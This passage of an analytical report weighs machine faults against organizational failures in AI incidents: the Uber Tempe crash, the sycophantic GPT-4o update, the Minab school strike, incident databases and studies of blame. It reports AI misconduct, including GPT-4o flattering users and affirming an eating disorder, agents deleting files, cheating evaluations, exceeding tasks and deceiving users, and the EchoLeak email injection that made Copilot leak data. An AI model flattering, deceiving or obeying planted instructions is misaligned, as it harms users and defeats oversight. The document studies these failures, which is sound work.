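On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, examines both the car and the company. It uses the car's own data to reconstruct how the software classified Herzberg:

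| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | None, or along the next lane |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's way | None |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

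Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its human operators to handle jaywalkers, using motorized dummies.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, even the hardest braking the software allowed could not prevent the crash. In that situation, the software was designed only to slow the car gently and sound an alarm, so the operator was warned 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

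The Volvo had its own emergency brake, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the brake avoided a collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's explanation, that engineers feared an oversensitive brake, fits the one-second delay better than it fits the disabling of Volvo's brake. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the car could not prioritize between two sets of braking commands. After the crash, Uber solved both problems by changing its radar frequency and working out the priorities with Volvo, and it left the Volvo brake on.

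Uber relied on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene when the software could not. She spent about a third of the trip looking down, and investigators found that her phone was streaming a television show throughout. They estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The company knew that operators used their phones. It caught 18 of them doing so between April 2017 and February 2018, although its managers rarely checked the videos from inside the cars. In autumn 2017 it also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road.

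Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing group, emailed a warning to executives and lawyers. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes him as writing that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he also asked for the second crew member back. The executives had little time to act on his email, but such frequent damage should have prompted them to act without it. Accepting so many minor accidents as part of testing would be a good example of Vaughan's normalization of deviance.

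The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures to keep them attentive, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but nobody whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

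The NTSB named one person's lapse as the main cause, but it addressed all six of its recommendations to organizations: two to the federal road safety agency, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle officials and one to Uber.

Better software might also have prevented the crash. Uber simulated it with a version from September 2018, which recognized Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The causes overlapped, as they did at the accounting firm, because changing the software, leaving Volvo's brake on or having an attentive operator would probably each have been enough to prevent the crash.

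The crash is stronger evidence for the institutional account than Robodebt is, because investigators examined the machine closely and still found serious organizational failures. But the software's fault was poor perception, not a disposition to get around its operator, so the crash can't show how well a second crew member or a better safety culture would control a system with that disposition.

### Who took the blame

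Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney (2019), who had taken the case because the local prosecutor had worked with Uber, found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as reported in Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

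*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares some human operators of automated systems to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator in a *moral crumple zone* has limited control over the system but takes the blame when it fails. This protects the technology's reputation and can hide the part its designers and managers played.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Automation does most of the flying on such aircraft, so pilots get out of practice but must take over suddenly when something goes wrong. Regulators certify an autopilot if it gives the pilots a specified amount of time to take control. If the pilots then fail, regulators still consider the autopilot sound, so the fault can only lie with the cockpit crew.

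Not every accident creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that no dose had been delivered. News reports blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Blame is more likely to fall on an operator in the first days after a well-publicized accident. Soon after the Tempe crash, the city's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible.

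Vasquez fits Elish's definition only partly. She had a clear view, a brake pedal and enough time to use it, and she knew the company banned phones. Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the television show played on another. If they were right, Uber's messaging system had distracted her, which would strengthen the case for calling her a crumple zone. However, she had told investigators she was using the car's tablet, and the tablet's data did not support this.

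But Uber had also given Vasquez a job that people do badly. The NTSB cites research showing that the less often an automated system fails, the worse operators become at noticing its failures. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Another operator might have been looking at the road that night, but Uber had already caught 18 operators with phones and could not expect every operator to stay attentive. Restoring the second crew member and leaving Volvo's automatic braking on would probably have reduced the risk more than replacing Vasquez.

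Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but the criminal case held only her criminally responsible for a failure that had several other causes. Elish's idea describes the prosecution better than it does the NTSB's inquiry, which examined those causes in detail. It also shows that people can blame the person closest to the failure instead of the machine or the institution.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

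After OpenAI's April 2025 update, GPT-4o had a learned tendency to please or mislead people, unlike the Robodebt formula and Uber's car. It flattered users, encouraged their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger pangs and dizziness. It answered, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

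OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's flattery to both its training and OpenAI's decision to release the update. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores OpenAI uses in training. OpenAI wrote that this and other changes probably weakened the main score that had kept flattery in check. Users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right, so the model learned to agree with them more.

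Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but it had no test for flattery that a model had to pass before release. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI went ahead with the release, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

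The update began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI has not estimated how many people the update harmed. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a rare effect could have reached many of them.

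As in the invented two-by-two example, most of the risk came from having both faults at once. OpenAI would not have released the flattering model if it had listened to its testers, and the same weak review would have done no damage that week if the model hadn't been flattering.

The faults were also connected, because OpenAI used people's approval both to train GPT-4o and, in part, to decide whether it was ready. A model that has learned to please its users will tend to do well in a trial that measures whether users are pleased, even if it doesn't recognize the trial or try to deceive anyone. The testers' unease was more useful because they were judging the model by a different standard.

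OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block its release, even when the only evidence is an expert's impression, and to test models for flattery. Both are changes to the organization, but they are meant to detect a disposition in the model. A company that denied that models have dispositions would have no reason to make these changes.

OpenAI was investigating itself, so it chose which facts to publish. Its admission that it overruled its testers is more credible because it is embarrassing, but the company didn't say who made the decision or how strongly the testers objected. Before the Hugging Face attack a year later, OpenAI's staff again noticed odd behaviour and allowed the work to continue.

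### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab, killing at least 123 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths in total and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

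American forces were using Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The public doesn't know how much this recommendation determined the decision. The Pentagon began an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but Newsweek reported that it had not released its findings by 26 November.

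For now, the best evidence about the cause comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg about the unpublished inquiry. They blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan (2026) summarizes their account in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, published in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration. The title names only AI as a cause, although most of the failures listed are organizational. Erfan adds that the military had cut back its office for protecting civilians and had come to rely on AI for work that used to take analysts hours.

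Questions also remain about what officials knew after the strike. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reports, citing officials involved in the inquiry, that they knew within hours that the US military was responsible. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, which was at war with the United States, so the claim needs confirmation. President Trump publicly blamed Iran before the inquiry had finished. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike.

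Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Retired American general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, we would still know little about how much control that person had. Newsweek reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people were presumably working at once, and planners may have chosen some targets long before. But an officer who had only a minute or two to approve a recommendation, and no newer images to compare it with, would fit Elish's definition of a moral crumple zone much better than Vasquez does.

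To judge what part Maven played, investigators would need to know what information it had. If its images were older than the school, an analyst working without AI could have made the same mistake, and whoever failed to update them would be mainly at fault. If it had newer images and still recommended the site, the system itself would explain more of the mistake. And if analysts had stopped checking because Maven usually seemed right, the military would have had the same complacency problem as Uber. None of these explanations requires Maven to have had aims of its own, and nothing reported so far suggests that it did.

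The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has tightened its rules for choosing targets and is using more AI to verify intelligence. The new checks could help if they draw on more recent information, but they are likely to let the same mistakes through if they rely on the same outdated images.

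## What incident counts can and cannot show

Public inquiries study a few disasters closely, while incident databases collect many more events with little detail about each. A count of how often the AI was to blame in these databases depends heavily on what journalists cover, what companies disclose and how the people classifying incidents choose between overlapping causes.

### The collections

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms and near-harms involving AI. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) traces the idea to aviation, where shared accident records have helped make flying safer. But specialists compile the aviation records through long investigations, while the AI database relies mainly on news articles. One event can produce several articles, and by March 2026 the database had 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber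 Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the database hosts several classification schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. One scheme records technical causes and marks each as "known" or "potential". Another records only the harm, and covered just 214 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared.

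A group at MIT has a simpler scheme, which it first developed for a different kind of collection. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, gathered 1,725 risks from 74 documents and coded 1,480 of them by cause. They attributed 42% to a decision or action by an AI system and 38% to one by humans. The other 21% were unclear or arose from people and AI interacting. (The figures don't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

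These are percentages of the risks that people have written about, and a risk can be in the repository without ever having harmed anyone. Slattery and colleagues did not measure how likely or severe the risks were.

The two categories also don't match the misalignment and institutional accounts. The "human" category includes both a swindler who clones someone's voice and a company that skips a safety test, while the "AI" category includes systems with harmful goals and systems that make ordinary mistakes. In an earlier version of the repository, described by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), only 7% of the risks concerned an AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals. Even those are hard to assign because, under the repository's definition, people may introduce such behaviour during development.

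Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address harms attributed to people with training requirements and harms attributed to AI with technical standards. But the best remedy for a harm attributed to one may be to change the other. In the Tempe crash, for example, an automatic brake could have made up for an inattentive operator.

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* later applied the group's scheme to 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, using a language model to classify them. The group has spot-checked the labels but has not finished validating them systematically. About half the incidents were intentional, and the share attributed to humans rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

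That rise is poor evidence for the institutional account, because fraud and deepfakes grew over the same years and many of the humans involved were presumably criminals. It also doesn't show that AI systems became safer. If 100 of 200 incidents are AI failures one year and 100 of 400 the next, the AI share falls from 50% to 25% even though the number of AI failures stays the same.

### What companies disclose

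*Documented AI Agent Incidents* deals directly with misalignment. METR, which later investigated the Hugging Face attack, began the collection with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The collection lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

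No agent in the collection effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be less likely to end up in the collection. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

The sources of the 44 cases also make it hard to compare companies:

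| Source | Cases |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| METR's own evaluations | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

Anthropic's publications supplied nearly half the cases. A company that published nothing would look better in this table, whatever its agents did. METR chose its 18 cases because they were interesting. They came from evaluations in which it had found more than 100 successful attempts to cheat.

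All 44 cases involve an agent acting against someone's intention because METR was looking for such cases. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined 202 privacy and ethical incidents and attributed many of them to poor organizational decisions. The two collections cover different kinds of incident, so their findings don't conflict, and neither shows which kind of cause is more common overall.

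California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives a rare indication of how many incidents a company may leave out of its public disclosures. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

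If those figures are right, the public knew about no more than a third of the incidents. Publishing the rest would roughly triple OpenAI's public count without any change in its models or management. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents, so outsiders can't tell whether the undisclosed ones were minor. They also can't tell whether 80 incidents is a lot for a company that launches tens of thousands of agents in a single set of experiments.

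### Coding the same five incidents twice

Even with full disclosure, the totals would depend on how incidents are coded. The table below codes five cases from earlier sections in two ways. The "one cause" column records whether an AI or a human made the decision that led most directly to the harm. The other columns allow several causes, and a "yes" means that the factor contributed to the harm, whether or not anyone was to blame.

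| Incident | One cause | AI or software | Operator | Organization that built or ran it | Another organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion | AI | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes (storage provider) |
| Robodebt | Human | No | No | Yes | Yes (oversight offices) |
| Tempe crash | Human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (state of Arizona) |
| GPT-4o update | AI | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face attack | AI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes (flaws at Hugging Face) |
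| **Total** | **AI 3, human 2** | **4** | **1** | **4 or 5** | **4** |

If each incident is assigned one cause, AI accounts for 60% of the cases. But another coder could use the same two labels and look for the earlier decision that made the harm possible. That coder might label all five incidents "human" and put the AI share at zero, because people set up the storage, adopted the formula, switched off the brake, released the model and connected the agents to a shared server.

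When an incident can have several causes, the AI or software contributed to four of the five incidents, and at least one organization contributed to all five. These counts overlap, so they can't be shares of the harm. Any shares calculated from the table would also depend on how its columns are divided. If the disputed entry counts as a yes, the AI column has four of the 14 yeses, or 29%. Merging the two organization columns would leave 10 yeses and raise the AI share to 40% for the same incidents.

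Allowing several causes is more accurate, but it tends to favour the institutional account. Somebody built and ran every AI system, so a lenient coder can always find an organization that contributed. A stricter coder might count an organization only if it broke its own rules or skipped a precaution that similar organizations take. These five cases had already attracted inquiries or public arguments about who was at fault, which also made organizational causes easier to find.

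### The records needed to find causes

Ezell and colleagues offer a more detailed scheme for AI agents. It has three groups of causes, which can all contribute to the same incident:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, learning methods, standing instructions and *scaffolding*, the software that connects a model to its users and tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the situation, such as an unclear task, excessive permissions or a web page with malicious instructions.
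- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry it out. The term doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person.

At the accounting firm, training that rewarded finished tasks would be a system factor, and the account's permission to delete every client's files would be a contextual one. Deleting the folder without asking would be an error in choosing an action.

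But the scheme has no obvious place for the partners' own lapses, because it lacks the separate levels for supervision and the wider organization that aviation investigators use. A tally based on it would probably understate organizational failure. Sidhu and colleagues recommend also recording how an organization oversees a system, who approves changes and how staff pass on concerns.

To tell the three groups apart, investigators need the agent's activity logs, including its reasoning, as well as system documentation and tool records. Ideally, they would also have access to the model to rerun the incident. Public databases generally provide none of this.

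Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for a request from its user, or it may have identified them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The public information fits both explanations, but the difference matters because the first would be a plain mistake, while the second would suggest a worse disposition.

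The logs may also be gone by the time anyone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic normally kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and some customers had agreements under which it stored nothing by default.

### Missing uses and missing harms

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that can raise an incident count: people report more of the harm, people use AI more, or each use becomes more dangerous. Suppose incidents double from 100 to 200 while uses rise from one million to four million. The risk per use has halved, but a chart of incidents would make the problem look worse. For most kinds of harm, nobody has published the number of uses.

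The definition of a single incident is also unclear. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm among American users, or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, compared with 2 the year before. Nearly all of these presumably came from three entries that each described many users, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI. Three other entries were safety tests, in which no real user was at risk.

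Press coverage is also selective, so databases built from news reports underrepresent gradual harms and overrepresent sudden, dramatic events covered in English. A town that slowly loses its office jobs, or a government that gradually stops needing its citizens, may never produce an event for a journalist to report. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* shows no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year, although such harms made up 19% of the risks in the earlier version of the repository.

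This omission hides much of the structural risk that the institutional account describes. Databases built from news reports also miss misaligned agents that a company catches in its own tests and never discloses. These two gaps favour opposite accounts, and since nobody knows how large either is, we can't assume they cancel out.

Mandatory reporting fills only part of the gap. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" generally requires actual harm, so it leaves out near misses. California's definition covers loss of control of an advanced model only if it causes death or injury, although a separate clause covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for reporting AI near misses comparable to those in other high-risk industries. Near misses are useful evidence because an agent that tries and fails to delete a client's records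 may have the same disposition as one that succeeds.

### A comparison that could help

A better dataset would start with a narrow question. Mengesha and colleagues recommend specifying who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which events count and over what period. For storage agents, one might ask in how many runs over a given three months an agent with permission to delete files removed something without authorization. The dataset would also have to include the runs in which nothing went wrong.

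Suppose a storage company records 60 unauthorized deletions among customers who require confirmation and 40 among those who don't. If the first group ran agents 600,000 times and the second 10,000 times, the rates are 0.1 and 4 per thousand runs, so deletions were 40 times as common without confirmation. The counts alone would make confirmation look useless, or even harmful.

These rates could still mislead, because customers who require confirmation may also choose better models or give their agents easier work. The evidence would be stronger if the company introduced confirmation for everyone on the same day, as Railway did when it changed its interface after the PocketOS deletion. Comparing the rates before and after, for the same model doing the same kind of work, would give a reasonable estimate of how much the safeguard helped. When customers switch to a new model under unchanged rules,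 the change in rates would show how much the model matters. With enough such changes, researchers could replace the invented percentages in the two-by-two example with measured ones.

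## How the choice of account affects blame, research and law

Most people learn about an AI accident from one description, and its writer chose how much to say about the machine and how much about the company. Psychologists can test how this choice affects blame by giving different readers different versions of the same event. They can't run such an experiment on a research field or a legislature, so the evidence about research and law is weaker.

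### Anger at an algorithm

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* reports eight hiring studies by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues. In most of them, a technology company employs almost no women because its initial screening rates women's applications lower than men's. Some participants read that a human resources specialist did the screening, and others read that a self-learning algorithm did.

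In the main comparison, 770 Americans rated their outrage at the discrimination, which averaged 73 out of 100 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm. The effect size, which is the gap divided by the typical spread of answers, was 0.42, and it ranged from 0.26 to 0.80 in five further experiments. People seem to have been less outraged at the algorithm because they thought it was less prejudiced, since the gap disappeared once the researchers allowed for how prejudiced each screener seemed.

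In another study, 225 men read that rejected applicants were suing the company for intentional discrimination. Their agreement that the company was liable averaged 67 when a person had done the screening and 49 when an algorithm had, an effect size of 0.61. The participants may have been right to make this distinction, because the lawsuit required proof of intent and a company with a faulty program may not have intended to discriminate. American law also forbids some hiring practices that unintentionally put women at a disadvantage, but Bigman and colleagues did not ask about that kind of claim.

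Using an algorithm did not reduce people's final anger at the company. In a study of 458 people, participants rated their outrage at the company twice, before and after they learned about the discrimination:

| Screening by | Outrage before | Outrage after |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 11 | 60 |
| Algorithm | 24 | 65 |

Outrage toward the company that used an algorithm rose less, but only because people had disliked the use of an algorithm from the start. The difference between the final scores was small enough to be due to chance.

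Information about the people behind the algorithm had a larger effect. When participants read that its programmers worked for a firm known for treating women badly, their outrage averaged 5.8 on a seven-point scale, about the same as for a human screener. When the firm was known for treating women well, outrage averaged 5.0. So readers will consider the organization that made an algorithm if the description tells them something about it.

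It is also unclear how generally people see algorithms as less prejudiced than humans. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported four studies in which 1,252 participants judged the same discriminatory act to be more sexist when an algorithm did it. Bigman worked on both projects.

### Human-like wording

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns that describing AI in human terms can make developers and institutions seem less responsible for what it does. This is plausible, but experiments on this mostly show small effects or none.

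In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans seven or eight pages of ordinary articles about AI. One version mentioned that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading the articles, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility in short cases of harm.

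The study had 815 participants, of whom 718 read one of these versions. When the articles about language models and recommendation systems were combined, the results favoured no effect on how responsible people thought users, developers or the AI itself were. The other 97 participants read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. They came to think worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, so a single reading could change some opinions. But for how people ranked users and developers, the data were three to five times as likely if these articles had no effect as if they had one. For the AI itself, the result was inconclusive.

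Wording may affect how some readers assign responsibility. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) tested sentences that describe an AI as acting, like Google's statement that its Gemini model "can understand, explain and generate high-quality code". People with little experience of AI gave the AI more responsibility after reading such sentences. An effect limited to those readers would be hard to detect in a mixed sample like Hou's. The effect could also build up over years of reading news, which a one-hour study cannot measure.

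Bigman and colleagues told some participants that the screening algorithm developed tastes and opinions "just like a human being", and others that it was a tool for calculation. The first description made the algorithm seem more prejudiced (60 against 46 out of 100), but outrage was 52 in both groups. The researchers had expected the human-like description to increase outrage. They suggest it did not because people may also be more forgiving towards a machine that seems human.

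A correlation in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* looks like better support for the Brookings warning, though it is weak. Participants divided responsibility for harms among an AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Those who thought the AI had more of a mind tended to give it a larger share and the company a smaller one, but the correlations with the company's share were only about −0.2. Because the shares had to add up to 100, anyone who gave the AI more also had to give someone else less. On average, the AI received only 8%, the programmer 40% and the company 35%.

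### Who pays for the AI's share

People do sometimes blame an AI, especially if it chose how to do the harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments about an AI that makes money by hacking bank accounts. In the second, 162 people rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100:

| Version of the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
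|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack the banks | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

The version in the first row corresponds roughly to misuse, and the versions in the other two rows correspond roughly to misalignment. It made almost no difference whether the AI had also chosen the goal. A company that wants to reduce the blame on its customers therefore has a reason to stress that the AI chose its own methods.

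In a later experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants judged the developer to be a major cause in both versions. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. If the same is true outside the laboratory, people who hear more about a company's failures may still see the machine as a cause.

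Courts have to assign fault to people or organizations, because an AI can't pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm, including one where an AI deletes a business's data. At first the participants could assign part of the fault to the AI, and 36% did so in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

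Three participants began with the same answer in a case about a leaked manuscript, then went different ways:

| | Victim | Company that deployed the AI | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

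Participant A assigned the AI's whole share of fault to the company. B divided it roughly in proportion to the fault each party already had. C shifted fault from the company to the other two parties. Suppose the loss was $100,000, the court subtracts the victim's share, and each defendant pays only its own share. Under A's answer, the victim would receive $90,000, including $55,000 from the company. Under C's, the victim would receive $75,000, including $30,000 from the company.

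In 71 of the 97 answers where people had blamed the AI (73%), they increased the share of blame they gave the victim or the user. But most of those increases were no larger than B's method would produce. The victim or the user received more than that in only 26 of the 95 answers that could be compared (27%). Even 27% may overestimate how often blame for an AI moves to the wrong person, because some people would have changed their minds on a second attempt whatever the researchers told them.

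Legislators can make a company pay for harm involving its AI even if jurors believe the AI acted by itself. An employer is generally liable for an employee's share of the fault, and courts could treat a company and its AI the same way. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect their full damages from any careless deployer or user. The European Union will hold producers liable, without proof of negligence, for defective AI products released from 9 December 2026.

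### Distant catastrophes and present harms

Critics of the misalignment account often say that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group saw five news headlines with opening lines about AI causing a catastrophe, another saw five about its present harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. All the participants then rated various dangers.

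Headlines about catastrophe made people more inclined to think AI could cause one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and in the first study they slightly increased it. Only in the second study was there any sign that they distracted people from present harms, whose impact people rated 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for the number of hypotheses, and the third and largest study did not reproduce it. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more likely to cause the present harms than the catastrophes.

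*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also finds little support for the distraction argument, because attention to current harms in policy and public debate held steady or grew alongside discussion of extinction. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post, argues that this is normal, since people who become worried about one danger from AI tend to start worrying about others.

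*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A participant in their study can rate two dangers as high, but a foundation that funds one project has less money for another. The study also compared distant harms with present ones, rather than machines with institutions. Bias in a hiring program is a present harm that comes partly from a model, while the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is a distant harm that comes from institutions.

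### What safety researchers work on

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that people often define the field as mainly or only about catastrophes from future AI systems. If researchers followed that definition, work on more ordinary failures would be scarce. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh checked this in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed papers, and found a lot of work on practical problems with existing systems, such as models that fail on slightly altered inputs or whose workings nobody can interpret.

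The review shows that safety researchers don't think only about extinction. But both of those examples are problems with models, so they don't show that the researchers study institutions. Researchers can work on practical, present-day problems and still focus mainly on the machine.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), by Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, categorized 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It identified three areas where the companies had published little or nothing and seemed unlikely to gain much incentive to do more. One was safety among many interacting agents, the technical topic closest to structural risk. Experiments like those of Srinivasan and Paliskara have since begun to fill that gap. The paper counted only technical research, so its total could not have included a study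 of how a company handles warnings.

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, tries to explain how the field came to have these interests. It describes a community that grew out of the study of existential risk and effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources. The paper argues that the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. Someone might read a forum, get career advice there, win a prize for an essay on misalignment and then take a research job, meeting much the same ideas at each stage.

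This is a believable account of how a shared view survives, but it doesn't show how the same people would otherwise have used their time and money. Donors who feared misaligned AI might have funded studies of corporate safety culture, but they might equally have funded pandemic prevention. Researchers who cared only about institutions would have had little reason to run the tests in which models blackmailed executives or sabotaged training.

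Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, by Shah and colleagues, sets out technical measures against misuse and misalignment and explicitly leaves structural risk mostly to the wider society. This is reasonable for a paper by engineers, who can retrain a model but can't change the market in which their employer competes. It also follows from the plan's definition of structural harms as those that no single organization could prevent by behaving better. A company that accepts this definition can conclude that someone else is responsible for the problem, and so can all its competitors.

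Organizational failure is even easier to overlook. None of the plan's categories (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) specifically covers developers whose managers don't act on what their staff tell them. DeepMind may well handle such problems elsewhere, but a researcher who used the plan as a list of topics would not think to study them.

### Klonick's argument about remedies

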